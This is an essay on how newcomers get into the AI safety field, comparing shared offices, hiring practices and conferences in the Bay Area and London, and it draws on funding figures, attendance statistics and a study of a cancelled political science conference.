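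In June 2023 the author added a note that took back part of the argument. They still thought the Bay Area was great, but said they had been overconfident and had left out reasons a visit might fail, such as having no easy way into the scene or not being very extraverted. Much of their own benefit had depended on their personality and the spaces they could use. They had since learned that visitors quite often got substantially less out of it, and that perhaps as many people disliked the place as liked it. Common complaints were the gender ratio, a lack of variety among people and fear of an echo chamber. The author also acknowledged that they had not compared Berkeley with the hubs in London, Oxford and Cambridge.

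Another reader had lived in the Bay Area for about two and a half years and found it somewhat hard to get into EA and rationalist circles. They thought people without friends there or an invitation to an office might have a similar experience.

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter who said the essay read like a guide to social climbing. The commenter argued that its advice amounted to finding the cool people, staying near them and getting good at signalling, which would apply to any scene with a prestige hierarchy, not just EA. The commenter accepted that some climbing can be useful or even necessary, but objected that learning Berkeley's manners takes time away from work such as learning the mathematics needed to understand agency.

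Someone else objected that all advice has opportunity costs, and that the author had reported working harder in Berkeley than ever before. The author replied that being well connected and doing useful work were pretty similar for a community organiser, but less so for technical researchers. This fits the evidence that connections matter most for generalists.

The number of people who can benefit is also limited. A member of the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that places in offices and meetings with well-known people are at least somewhat zero-sum. A researcher who has time to meet three people a week can't meet more just because 30 more visitors have flown in. The same team member guessed that newcomers would do better to arrive with a project and work hard on it than to hang around and network.

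A summer in Berkeley is also harder for some people than for others. One commenter said the system disadvantages people who have to provide for a family, people who get homesick and people who are bad at schmoozing. The same commenter defended the system, arguing that rising within it takes skills that effective altruists value and that the difficulty weeds out people who aren't serious. This argument is unconvincing for parents, who may be serious but unable to leave for the summer. It is not much more convincing for shy researchers, whose jobs mostly don't involve schmoozing.

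Money matters in a similar way. Another reader offered a wild guess that a motivated person who moved to the Bay Area would have a 60% chance of finding a good full-time job within a month. Someone with wealthy parents should probably move on those odds. Someone living on savings who didn't find a job could run out of money in an expensive city with few friends to help. Someone replied that, in theory, funders would cover this risk for promising AI safety people. But a newcomer would have to know that before deciding whether to move, and people tend to learn such things after they arrive.

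### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone told its members in January 2023 that the offices would close, and shut them on 24 March. The main reason was that Habryka had come to doubt whether effective altruism and the AI safety field were doing more good than harm, and so whether he should help them grow. He thought people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding the leading AI companies. His doubts grew after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed amid fraud in November 2022.

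But some complaints were about what happens when ambitious people, money and status collect in one place. Habryka thought the two offices had made inner-circle dynamics a lot worse. Although he was about as well connected as anyone in Berkeley, he worried about being left out of some important group. He and Pace also describe a change in the newcomers. Pace saw more careerists, and someone he interviewed often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about a piece of research or trying to work out how to get rewards from the system.

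The offices led to less collaboration than Pace had hoped. He thought that few new projects had begun there, except between people who already had a long history together. He had good reason to want the offices to succeed, so this is fairly good evidence that putting researchers in the same building doesn't automatically make them work together. But this was only his impression, and he didn't give a count of projects.

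The offices may have helped people learn faster. One person who used the offices during a summer at MATS estimated that talking to so many alignment researchers had more than tripled how fast they learned. This estimate is subjective and compares the offices with a place that had no other alignment researchers, so a small research group in another city might have provided much of the same gain.

Habryka also said many people found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley and reported having better ideas once they got away, though he did not know whether their work had improved. When a reader asked why, one of the operators blamed a high-stakes but ambiguous status hierarchy, in which people felt they had to adopt certain views to show good judgement.

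These are the views of two disillusioned people at a bad moment. Habryka suspected that some of his gloom was ordinary discomfort at seeing his social world become more professional. Pace interviewed the leaders of three resident organisations and 13 other users before the closure, and became more hopeful because they described benefits he hadn't known about. Their account is most believable where it reflects badly on them, as when they describe turning away awkward people.

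Closing the offices did little to disperse the people who worked there. FAR AI, one of the three resident organisations, opened its own shared office, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley the same month. It soon had about 30 members and was aiming for 40 to 50.

### What exists in 2026

Newcomers now have more ways in, and many of them start with a public application form.

Constellation has changed the most. It is now an independent nonprofit, and more than 100 researchers use its Berkeley centre. Its *Visiting Fellowship* accepts a new group every quarter for three to six months, and covers travel, housing and weekday meals but pays no salary. Applicants should already be working full-time on AI safety or something close to it. Fellows can't take part remotely, because Constellation considers meeting people in person one of the main benefits. The programme suits someone who has a job or grant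 and wants a network, so it isn't an option yet for the engineer in Warsaw.

Her best chance at Constellation would be Astra, a five-month fellowship with a senior mentor. Fellows get $8,400 a month plus a research budget, according to *Astra Fellowship*, a listing for the 2026 round. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, although, as with MATS, many might have done so anyway. Constellation also planned to start a three-month residency for generalists in summer 2026, which could matter more than another research fellowship.

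Constellation still has informal ways in. Anyone can email to refer a candidate for the visiting fellowship, and Constellation offers "select individuals and teams" short visits and ongoing access. One of its four stated strategies includes placing people in influential jobs.

FAR Labs is easier for a stranger to try. It takes applications from individuals as well as organisations, hosts visitors free for up to four weeks and charges longer-term members enough to cover its costs, according to FAR.AI's *Programs*. For one talk in 2026, FAR Labs sent everyone who had a place a door pass that worked all day from 9 a.m. Other evening events are harder to get into. Ai Salon, which runs small discussion groups, held one there on how AI safety funding works and warned that it couldn't always accept everyone.

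FAR.AI's grants are much less open than its desks. It has $12 million from Coefficient Giving to pass on to researchers, but says it can evaluate only people nominated by experts with a strong record. It plans to open public calls soon. Until then, the chance of meeting a nominator might be a better reason to spend a month at FAR Labs than the free desk.

Lightcone Infrastructure runs Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus that has hosted MATS and several conferences since 2023, according to LessWrong. Only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's staff, are based there permanently, while more than 100 had lasting access to the old offices. Lighthaven charges for most things, and its operators think this has made people less sycophantic towards them. Most newcomers get access by attending an event or joining a programme.

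San Francisco has had its own centre, Mox, since early 2025. In its first year it had 183 members and hosted 377 events, and 50 to 80 people came in on a typical working day. Mox publishes a list of its members, in contrast to the secret addresses of 2022. Anyone could register for its AI Safety Coworking Day, where Mox scheduled office hours with Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds projects. At one event, Anthropic researchers presented a paper on misalignment before publishing it.

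Insiders still get some advantages at Mox. Staff of 19 partner organisations, including MIRI, Redwood and MATS, can use it for free. When Mox announced this scheme, it offered two free visits a month and a faster decision for guests who applied for full membership. It also invited AI safety people visiting from other cities to get in touch, so a connection to a partner organisation helps but isn't essential.

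All of this depends on donors. In early 2026, Mox was spending about $130,000 a month and earning about $100,000. It had only a few months of cash left before it raised $450,000 in March. Lightcone Infrastructure had warned that it would probably shut down and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million for the year. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows a total of $1,457,155. Someone who moves to Berkeley for a particular building may underestimate the risk that it will close.

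An open application also does little for someone who can't come at short notice. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes recruiting for a two-week San Francisco programme for people who want to found AI safety organisations. The organisers got funding about a week before the start. They told everyone they knew and advertised widely, which brought five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. By 2 December they had found 30 participants and were turning good people away. Anyone who needed a visa had almost no chance, although nobody meant to exclude foreigners or people with a notice period.

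### Two newcomers and one invitation

Suppose Ines and Tomas, two equally able programmers with the same savings, arrive in Berkeley for three months. A friend gets Ines a desk in an office full of AI safety researchers. Tomas knows nobody and works in his rented room.

At lunch, Ines hears that a fellowship closes on Friday and that one of its mentors badly wants people who can build evaluations. Tomas can find the deadline in a public directory, but not what the mentor wants, so he sends a more generic application. His disadvantage is probably modest, and he could reduce it by going to open events at Mox.

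By the second month, the researcher at the next desk has seen Ines drop a bad idea and finish a good one. That researcher can give her the detailed endorsement that employers told MATS they value highly. Nobody in the field can give Tomas one, however good his code is. This is probably Ines's largest advantage, and it comes from working beside someone for weeks, which a party can't provide.

Her neighbour also warns her that another team has already tried her first idea and explains why it failed, which saves her a month. If both of them later take an anonymous work test, Ines may well score higher, although the two were equally good when they arrived.

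Ines's colleagues invite her to dinner, one of their houses has a spare room, and she starts looking for a way to stay. She applies for six jobs in the field. Tomas eats alone most evenings, applies for no jobs in the field, and goes home when his lease ends. Anyone studying the application records would conclude that Ines was more motivated, because the records don't include the dinners or the spare room.

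Ines became a better researcher, and that part of her gain also benefits AI safety. The rest came mostly from being the one who got the desk, since Tomas would probably have earned a similar endorsement if the friend had been his. Four free weeks at FAR Labs would give him the lunches and the gossip about deadlines, but would probably be too short for anyone to judge his work. He would do better with a longer stay and a small project that an experienced researcher had agreed to supervise.

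## How does London differ from the Bay Area?

London is much closer to Warsaw than California is, so the engineer might try it first. As far as public accounts show, AI safety researchers in London meet mainly in offices and at scheduled events, and the city has no well-known equivalent of Berkeley's group houses and private parties. One of London's largest safety employers is also part of the civil service, which by law must hire openly unless an exception applies. These differences make it easier for a stranger to see how the field works in London. But the city's nonprofits depend on some of the same people and much of the same money as Berkeley's.

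### The main shared office

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023 and now has an office near Old Street. Its founders, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, argued that London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. They also thought London had many engineers and researchers who wanted to work on AI safety but would not or could not move to California.

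In April 2025, LISA housed Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Leap Labs, a small research company; and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. It also hosted training programmes, including LASR Labs, PIBBSS, Pivotal, ARENA (which teaches machine-learning skills for safety research) and part of MATS. LISA offers these programmes lunchtime talks, a weekly breakfast club and access to well-known researchers.

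Joining a programme is probably the best way in for a newcomer. In May 2024, LISA offered affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation memberships. By December 2025, its *Membership overview* listed only visiting members and organisations. Visiting members can use the communal areas, join the Slack group and reserve a desk, but the scheme is for people who mainly work elsewhere. Someone with no employer or programme apparently can no longer apply for a permanent desk.

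LISA has been more open about its criteria than Berkeley's offices were in 2022. According to Fox and colleagues, it selected residents for agreement with its mission, research competence and "cultural fit", and most would have a record of good safety research "or a convincing reference". Personal connections can still matter a lot under these criteria. Habryka came to regret turning away awkward people from the Lightcone offices, and a test of cultural fit could easily exclude similar people. LISA had also so far advertised itself only by word of mouth.

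Some evidence suggests that a desk at LISA can lead to a job. In testimonials that LISA collected, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs says she values the office as "a hiring pipeline" and met her company's first full-time research hire there. She also says members can often personally refer one another to relevant people in government and at other AI companies. Henry Sleight, writing for MATS, says one of its London scholars took a role at a LISA member organisation.

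LISA gathered these testimonials itself, around the end of 2023, and pointed donors to them. Four of the five people who wrote them also sat on its advisory board. The testimonials can't show how often a desk leads to a job, and none comes from anyone who left disappointed. Still, Rumbelow's example is specific enough to be believable.

LISA told donors that its advisory board, made up of the heads of member organisations, decided on new members together with two of LISA's directors. Employers therefore helped choose who sat near them and could later hire from that group, so getting a desk could be the first step towards a job that was never advertised. However, Rumbelow's recruit had been through ARENA, which had nearly 400 applicants for its next course. A stranger could have got the same job by applying to ARENA.

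### Other places to meet people

A second shared office, LEAH (originally short for London EA Hub), is five minutes' walk from Farringdon station and takes people working on any pressing global problem. According to its application form, LEAH has 36 desks, won't invite everyone who applies, and tries to reply within about a week. Anyone who wants to come for a single day can email instead of applying.

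Arcadia Impact's *LEAH Coworking Space* reports that the office cost £140,090 for one year, or about £25 per recorded visit. That implies roughly 5,600 visits, or a little over 20 on a typical working day, few enough that regulars would soon recognise a newcomer. Arcadia Impact's staff have also worked on LASR Labs, Safe AI London and effective altruism groups at four London universities. The office has since become the Impact First Coworking Space, dropping effective altruism from its name.

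People interested in policy might do better at GovAI, a research organisation for AI governance. GovAI moved from Oxford to King's Cross in April 2025 and then began to offer coworking space, networking events and a visitors' programme, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Speakers at one evening event that November included the government's AI minister, a safety researcher from Google DeepMind and the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. A junior researcher in the audience could have met people from all three institutions. Other events are harder to get into, such as a closed discussion in September 2025 for 10 to 15 experts.

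GovAI's three-month fellowship is open to strangers but very competitive. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications and took 81 fellows in London and Washington, or about one in 220, while MATS accepts about one in 18. Many of GovAI's applications may have been casual, so a serious candidate's chances were probably better than one in 220. For summer 2026, GovAI planned a new London track for people with experience in operations, communications, events and similar work, which could help generalists.

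Google DeepMind is much harder to describe from a newcomer's point of view, because few people have publicly described how its safety teams recruit in London. Outsiders can meet its researchers at other organisations. Neel Nanda and Tom Everitt, for example, have both given talks at LISA, and Everitt supervised the doctorate of LISA's first research director. Fox and colleagues report that DeepMind hired some of LISA's residents, but don't say how they got the jobs.

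One first-hand account suggests that newcomers are warmly welcomed once they get into an event. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (Lim, 2026) describes a two-day workshop that FAR.AI ran in London in March 2026, which Lim attended after coming from physics and industry through a fellowship in Cambridge. Only about 15% of the fellows who applied were invited. Lim had three or four scheduled conversations a day and met a possible collaborator over coffee. Two people separately recommended the same researcher, who then gave detailed criticism of Lim's project.

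Lim thought the selection helped, because everyone had passed a certain bar and so trusted each other a little from the start. The community organiser who spent a summer in Berkeley had said the same about the offices there in 2022. FAR.AI is a Berkeley organisation, so this welcome may have little to do with London.

### How the AI Security Institute hires

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a 2010 law applies to its recruitment. Under that law, departments must select civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition", as the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) explains. The Commission, an independent regulator, interprets this rule and checks whether departments follow it.

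In an ordinary hiring round, AISI publishes its requirements in advance. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager*, a 2026 advertisement, lists all the selection criteria for the interviews, as the Commission's rules require. For technical jobs, AISI's *Careers* page lists a CV, a short written statement, one or two skills tests and two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. A stranger therefore has more information to prepare with than they would get from an employer who mainly hopes for a trusted colleague's recommendation. Publishing the criteria also makes it harder for a manager to reject someone for a reason that wasn't in the advertisement.

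However, the law allows exceptions. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds, including those for temporary appointments, secondments and people with highly specialist skills. Departments can make many temporary appointments, usually for up to two years, without the Commission's approval, but they need it for the most senior or best-paid posts. According to the Civil Service Commission (2024), exceptions accounted for 6,977 of 98,328 appointments across the civil service in 2023–24, or about 7%.

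AISI has relied on appointments without open competition for some of its most important posts. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI asked for help in 2024 because the specialists it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, which is very hard to match with a normal civil service competition. The Commission piloted "class approvals", which let AISI make several appointments without open competition, under conditions set before it had identified the people. Candidates still had technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report whom it appointed. The Commission was happy with the pilot and expanded it.

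The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom AISI appointed under these exceptions, with notification dates from April to October 2025. All got 24-month terms. They included the head of alignment, the head of testing, the chief information security officer and several engineers.

These 15 posts are a lot for an organisation with an estimated 50 technical staff in September 2025, even if that estimate was low and some of the posts weren't technical. The total may be higher, since the list leaves out jobs below a high pay threshold. In August 2024, DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request had already said that many of the department's recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute.

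The exceptions remove the protection of open competition where network hiring is most tempting, because an employer who urgently needs a rare specialist will naturally begin with the specialists it knows. AISI could still have advertised these jobs or interviewed people it had never met, so none of this shows that it hired friends of its staff.

### Does formal recruitment weaken the role of acquaintance?

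London probably does differ from the Bay Area when AISI decides whom to hire for its ordinary vacancies. A friend's praise can't easily replace a skills test, and a manager has to justify the choice against published criteria.

Formal rules have much less effect on what happens before someone applies. GovAI's fellows and research scholars have gone on to jobs at AISI, as have LISA residents. They may have heard about vacancies early and had probably done research that counted in their favour under the published criteria.

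Senior staff also recruit in person. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, wrote *Reflections on AISI* (2026) when he was about to leave. He invited experienced researchers interested in his job to contact him or the leadership, and said he was eager to pitch the institute to them. Anyone can read the invitation, but someone who already knows Irving will find it easier to accept. That person might still get only information and encouragement from the conversation, and then go through the same interviews as other candidates.

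AISI could help settle the question by publishing how many of its recruits first applied through an advertisement and how many already knew someone on the staff. The Commission publishes names, job titles and the exception used, but not how each person came to AISI's attention.

The engineer in Warsaw has a reasonable chance of being eligible, because AISI can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality. Some posts need a security clearance that usually requires two or more years of recent residence in the UK. Timing may be a bigger problem, since AISI listed no open technical research or engineering roles in November 2026.

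### Homes, parties and rationalists

People have written far less about how AI safety researchers live in London than in Berkeley. There is no comparable public evidence about how many London researchers share homes or whether their housemates help them find work. Group houses may be rarer in London, or their residents may not have written about them.

Some differences in daily life make shared houses less necessary in London. Fox and colleagues, who were trying to promote the city, claimed that its researchers and policymakers were all within 30 minutes of one another. AISI also allows hybrid working and has space in government offices in six other cities, including Edinburgh and Bristol, so its staff can live far from their colleagues. This presumably means fewer chance meetings at dinner.

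Hobbhahn (2022) spent about ten days in Berkeley and San Francisco before he co-founded Apollo Research. He found the alignment scene very pleasant, with more professional and ambitious people and very good discussions, but called the housing and public transport awful. His visit was short, and London's scene has grown a great deal since then, but his example shows that someone can admire Berkeley's researchers and still build an organisation elsewhere.

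The Bay Area has a much larger rationalist community than London. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, written when MIRI was thinking of leaving the region, estimates that at least 400 rationalists lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. People had tried several times, for fun, to map all the social and professional ties among them, and each time they found that everyone was connected.

One visitor to London said that in the Bay Area it was easy to get invited to interesting events every week just by showing up. The visitor was surprised to find so little of this in London, even though the city had plenty of LessWrong readers and an active effective altruism community. Berkeley's head start might explain the difference, and so might Lightcone, which has no British equivalent. But newcomers who knew nobody in Berkeley found invitations much harder to get, so the visitor may have had more connections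 there than in London.

In London's smaller rationalist scene, the engineer would have fewer chances to stumble into a useful party, but she might also have less local culture to learn before people took her seriously. Public events may partly make up for the smaller number of parties. LISA's 2026 calendar includes hackathons, a talk on research into controlling AI systems and a conversation with Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. More than 120 people signed up for the MacAskill event. LISA also held a session for people who had just been to an EA Global conference, so effective altruism still seems to be an important part of the field's social life in London.

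Good comparisons from the last two years are scarce. Irving's essay is one of the few recent accounts by someone who knows both places. He calls AISI his favourite job so far, and is moving back to the Bay Area in 2026 for family reasons. He compares employers and kinds of research but doesn't discuss friends or housing. Nobody seems to have surveyed people who looked for safety work in both places, which would be the obvious way to find out where newcomers do better.

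### Government and money

London's clearest advantage is its closeness to government. Irving writes that in his first few days at AISI, colleagues asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. GovAI lends staff to the department that contains AISI, and according to BlueDot's testimonial, a civil servant regularly worked from LISA. Google DeepMind also works with the institute, as *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) explains. Someone in London can therefore move between research and government without changing cities, while an American who wanted to do the same would probably need to move to Washington.

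These ties also give newcomers another set of people who can vouch for them. A civil servant who has worked on technology policy may get to know AISI's staff without attending an effective altruism event. But the circle is still small, and the same few officials and researchers are likely to keep meeting each other.

London's nonprofits share the field's dependence on one funder. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Lightspeed Grants paid for LISA's first six months. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records three grants totalling about £2.5 million: £640,000 over two years for the coworking space, £563,600 in July 2024 and £1,268,000 in March 2025. LISA had estimated that a basic office for 120 researchers would cost $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 each, so Open Philanthropy has probably paid for much of LISA's work. Lightcone's offices cost about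 the same per person with access.

GovAI also receives money from Coefficient Giving, alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and smaller donors. A researcher who moves from Berkeley to London to get away from the field's main funder will therefore find that it funds both organisations. But Coefficient Giving is based in San Francisco, so lunches with its grantmakers, and the conflicts of interest they create, are probably rarer in London.

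Public money matters more in London. The government pays AISI's staff, so a philanthropist's change of mind would not directly threaten their jobs. The Bay Area also has plenty of safety jobs that don't depend on grants, but most are at AI companies.

Nvidia became a backer of UK safety research in October 2026, when it promised researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, according to *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* (Koopman, 2026) reported concern that this would make Britain more dependent on American technology. The computing can make experiments much cheaper, but it can't be used for salaries or the rent on a shared office, so organisations like LISA will still need grants.

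## What do conferences add, and who gets in?

The engineer in Warsaw could also meet employers at a conference, without moving. Many of the people who hire, fund and mentor spend the weekend there and set aside time for strangers. The biggest of these conferences are effective altruism events, so she would first have to convince the organisers that she understands the movement.

### Getting into EA Global

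The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA Global, a series of roughly three-day conferences. It also supports EAGx conferences, which local organisers run mainly for people in their own region. CEA's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* says EA Global is mostly for people who already act on the ideas of effective altruism, while EAGx is for people still deciding what to do with them. Both also cover subjects such as global health and animal welfare, but one field-builder estimates that AI safety accounts for about half of the attendees and sessions.

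The EA Global application form has three short questions. One member of the admissions team reads the answers, and one or two colleagues also read them in borderline cases. They look for context, meaning a sound grasp of effective altruism's main ideas, and for a plausible career plan based on those ideas. They may turn down someone who writes only that they plan to start an AI safety organisation, with no details or relevant experience, or someone who mainly wants to meet like-minded people. Since 2024 the team has given context less weight when an applicant has a lot of useful work experience.

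EA Global accepted 84% of its 3,460 applicants in 2024, compared with 76% in 2023 and 68% in 2019. MATS accepts about 6%. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that CEA kept the same bar for admission in 2025, when 2,943 different people attended, 28% more than the year before. Many people seem to think EA Global is much more exclusive than it is. One regular attendee reported spending three hours or more on an application, and the organisers suspect that many people who would get in never apply.

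Paying for the trip can be harder than getting in. A standard ticket costs $500, and students and job seekers can ask for a free one, but CEA can't cover everyone's travel. In 2024, 216 people cancelled because they couldn't afford to attend. By another count, 360 people stayed away from the Bay Area or London conference after CEA refused them travel support. The two groups may overlap, and some of the 360 probably had other reasons for not attending. But the admissions team rejected only about 540 people that year, so lack of money may have kept out roughly as many people as rejection did.

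CEA has since become better at giving travel money to people who need it. Attendees of the June 2025 London conference used about 98% of the travel support it approved, compared with 70–75% in the past, according to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025). Timing can still be a problem. In the comments on *EA Global London 2025*, one applicant needed to apply for a visa as soon as possible but was still waiting to hear about travel support. Travel support was again limited for London in May 2026, according to CEA's *EA Global* listing.

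### A weekend of one-to-ones

A week or two before the conference, the engineer would get access to Swapcard, an app with a profile of each attendee. She would write what she does, what she wants to discuss and what she can offer. Then she would look for people at organisations she might join and ask each for a short one-to-one meeting. Senior people are most in demand because they can offer jobs and mentorship, so she would probably spend many of her meetings with people only slightly further into their careers than she is.

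The 2025 London conference had 1,596 attendees and probably more than 10,000 meetings, according to *A reflection on EA Global London*. If each meeting involved two people, the average attendee had at least 12, or about four a day. Lim had about as many at FAR.AI's much smaller London workshop.

The engineer would also meet people over meals and at evening parties. CEA's code of conduct covers social events linked to the conference and forbids using the app to arrange meetings for romantic or sexual reasons. There is little good evidence on how the parties affect careers, although a chance conversation there could plausibly be as useful as a scheduled one.

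A conference can also teach newcomers what employers want. One skilled professional applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round and couldn't understand why. Shortly afterwards, the professional went to an EA Global and told a field-builder, "Oh, I get it now," presumably having learned how much the employer cared about context. The same field-builder suggests arriving a week before a conference and working from a local shared office, such as LISA or LEAH in London.

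Someone who has travelled to a networking event has already set the time aside, so agreeing to a one-to-one is easier for them there than on an ordinary day. One sceptic argued that anyone who would accept a one-to-one would also answer an email, which is probably true of some people.

### What the organisers measure

CEA's main measure used to be the number of new connections. It asked attendees how many people they had met whom they would feel comfortable contacting afterwards, then multiplied the average by attendance. This favours large conferences and counts a future employer the same as someone who was merely pleasant to talk to. In the comments on *The best EA Global yet and other updates*, a reader objected that the connections that matter are those that produce results. The organisers agreed and said they were looking for a way to count connections that do some good. About 80% of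 attendees in 2021 said they had made an important professional connection, a category that included potential jobs, funders and collaborators, though the organisers called these data "pretty scrappy".

The 2025 London conference had a net cost of about $850 per attendee, or nearly $1.4 million in total. With 10,000 or more meetings, that comes to roughly $140 per meeting at most. This leaves out what attendees spent themselves and may leave out some of CEA's overheads. Costs have probably fallen a lot. *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) puts EA Global at $1,500 to $2,500 per person and EAGx at $300 to $900, before staff salaries. If one meeting in a hundred led to a good hire, each hire would cost about $14,000, which would be reasonable, but nobody knows whether the rate is that high or closer to one in ten thousand.

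Attendees enjoy the conferences. Respondents at EA Global London 2025 rated their likelihood of recommending EA Global at an average of 9.07 out of 10, the highest score so far. Only 523 people answered, about a third of those present, so the score may overstate how much attendees as a whole liked the event.

CEA also tracks participants' jobs. Li and colleagues used public LinkedIn data to count people who held what CEA considers a high-impact job and had taken part in its programmes in the previous three years. The number rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to 2,700 in 2025, mostly because people who already knew CEA's programmes found new jobs. The programmes include courses, online events and a newsletter as well as conferences, and CEA says it isn't claiming to have caused the job changes.

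A better test would compare the later careers of people who narrowly got travel support with those of people who narrowly missed it.

### The San Francisco career fair

A careers coach in San Francisco organised a different sort of event in July 2026. The coach writes in *AI Safety Career Fair & Builders Summit SF* that people from many backgrounds struggled to find their way around the field, and that sending them to the next EAGx made little sense if they cared about AI safety but not effective altruism. So the coach designed the event mainly for experienced professionals and generalists, and deliberately didn't cater to technical researchers.

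It began on 18 July with a hackathon, where about 65 people produced 34 projects in a day. Participants could then show their project and résumé to employers at the fair on 24 July. The coach compares this to a work trial. One day is too short for that, but a project gives applicants whom employers don't know something to discuss besides their enthusiasm.

Sixteen organisations took part in the fair, including MATS, Epoch AI, Constellation and the Center for AI Safety. In the feedback survey, 72% of respondents reported some positive effect on their plans: 56% had new leads or contacts, and 16% were pursuing something they hadn't considered before. The average attendee discovered about three organisations that excited them and that they hadn't known about. When asked what they remembered, 88% named the fair, 59% one-to-ones and networking, and 31% the happy hour afterwards. Talks and workshops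 ranked lower.

These results are encouraging but weak. The coach doesn't give the number of attendees who answered, so the 72% could represent 20 people or 100. There was also no comparison group, such as applicants who didn't get a place, and almost anyone who spends a day among 16 employers will leave with new leads. The survey covered attendees' plans, not whether they got jobs.

The coach had put a lot of effort into a system that let employers invite promising candidates to a short interview after the fair. No organisation used it, because they all wanted to assess people further through their own application process. So the fair seems to have helped people find out where to apply, and perhaps be remembered, without letting them bypass that process.

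Ten organisations gave an average rating of 3.74 out of 5, and two gave consistently lower scores than the rest. The coach thinks fairs are less useful to employers who are already well known, have very specific needs or want candidates with a lot of context. Someone complained that there weren't enough jobs for the number of people attending, especially for generalists.

The coach guesses that 40% of attendees came from outside effective altruism, including people from cybersecurity and from the trust and safety teams that deal with abuse on online platforms. Yet the event depended on insiders. The coach personally invited most of the speakers and judges, and found that organisations were more likely to sign up after an email from Mox than after a cold email from the coach. Effective Altruism SF's local newsletter, *Welcome to July*, advertised both days, but the coach also contacted graduates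 of BlueDot's courses and a network of consultants.

A smaller evening event followed in September, aimed at people with experience in finance, law, recruiting or management. allai.events' *Bay Area Experienced Operators -> AI Safety Mixer* lists 71 attendees. Staff from ten organisations were due to attend, including two funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview. An operations manager at an ordinary company could have met more potential employers there than in months of applying online.

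### Smaller events and how people hear of them

The Curve is a conference about the future of AI that takes place in Berkeley each October. The Golden Gate Institute for AI describes the 2026 event as invitation-only, though anyone can apply, and puts attendance at about 250. Speakers in 2026 included the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the leader of an alignment team at Anthropic, two members of Congress and the president of a large trade union.

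This is a much wider range of people than effective altruism usually attracts, and the organisers deliberately invite people who disagree. But they also want participants who excel in their field and are already active in shaping AI, so The Curve is open to outsiders with power or a reputation, but much less open to an unknown engineer looking for her first job.

Word of mouth helps too. The organisers have a form for recommending friends and colleagues, and Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* asked readers to encourage people they knew to apply for the 2025 event. Hearing about the conference early also saves money. In 2026 an individual ticket cost $450 for people who applied by 1 July and $1,200 for those who applied after 21 August. The organisers offer further discounts but rarely pay for travel.

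LessOnline, a weekend festival at Lighthaven for bloggers and readers of LessWrong, is easier to get into because it sells tickets. A newcomer still has to know about LessWrong and want to spend a weekend with its readers.

Alignment workshops held beside machine-learning conferences attract a more academic crowd. FAR.AI held one in Seoul on 6 July 2026, alongside ICML, a major machine-learning conference. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people came from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations. Speakers included researchers from Alibaba, Tsinghua and ETH Zürich as well as OpenAI. A doctoral student already at ICML to present a paper can attend for little extra money, and may know the speakers from their papers rather than from parties in Berkeley. The engineer, who has no paper at ICML, would have much less reason to make the trip.

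Some organisers actively look for outsiders. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes a plan to bring 40 champion debaters to Lighthaven for a weekend in August 2026 and introduce them to AI safety. The debaters didn't need any prior knowledge of the field, but they did need a record of winning debates.

The Summit on Existential Security, at the other extreme, gathers leaders of the field. In a survey before the 2026 summit, the median attendee gave a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. A commenter pointed out that the group was heavily selected for agreement with a particular set of views. Someone replied that this was fair for an event about existential risk. People who share a goal can reasonably hold a planning meeting, but a funder who relies on such meetings to find new people will mostly find those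 who agree with the group's views.

### Evidence from a cancelled conference

Better evidence on what conferences do comes from political science. In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching New Orleans. It had already published the programme, so researchers know who would have been there.

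Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm* (2018), used this accident to measure how many collaborations the meeting would have produced. They checked whether each person on the programme from 2009 to 2012 later wrote a paper with another participant. They compared the change in 2012 with the change at a similar conference in the Midwest that went ahead. Their data cover 17,467 academics.

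The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. The drop was clear only between people at different institutions. Papers that participants in the cancelled meeting still published together appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on average. There are also signs that people write less within their existing circle of co-authors after a normal conference, which suggests that conferences help people find good partners they wouldn't otherwise have met.

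But the total number of papers people published did not detectably fall. They may have found co-authors elsewhere. A conference can change who works with whom without leading to much more research, and it could similarly change who gets hired without creating many more jobs.

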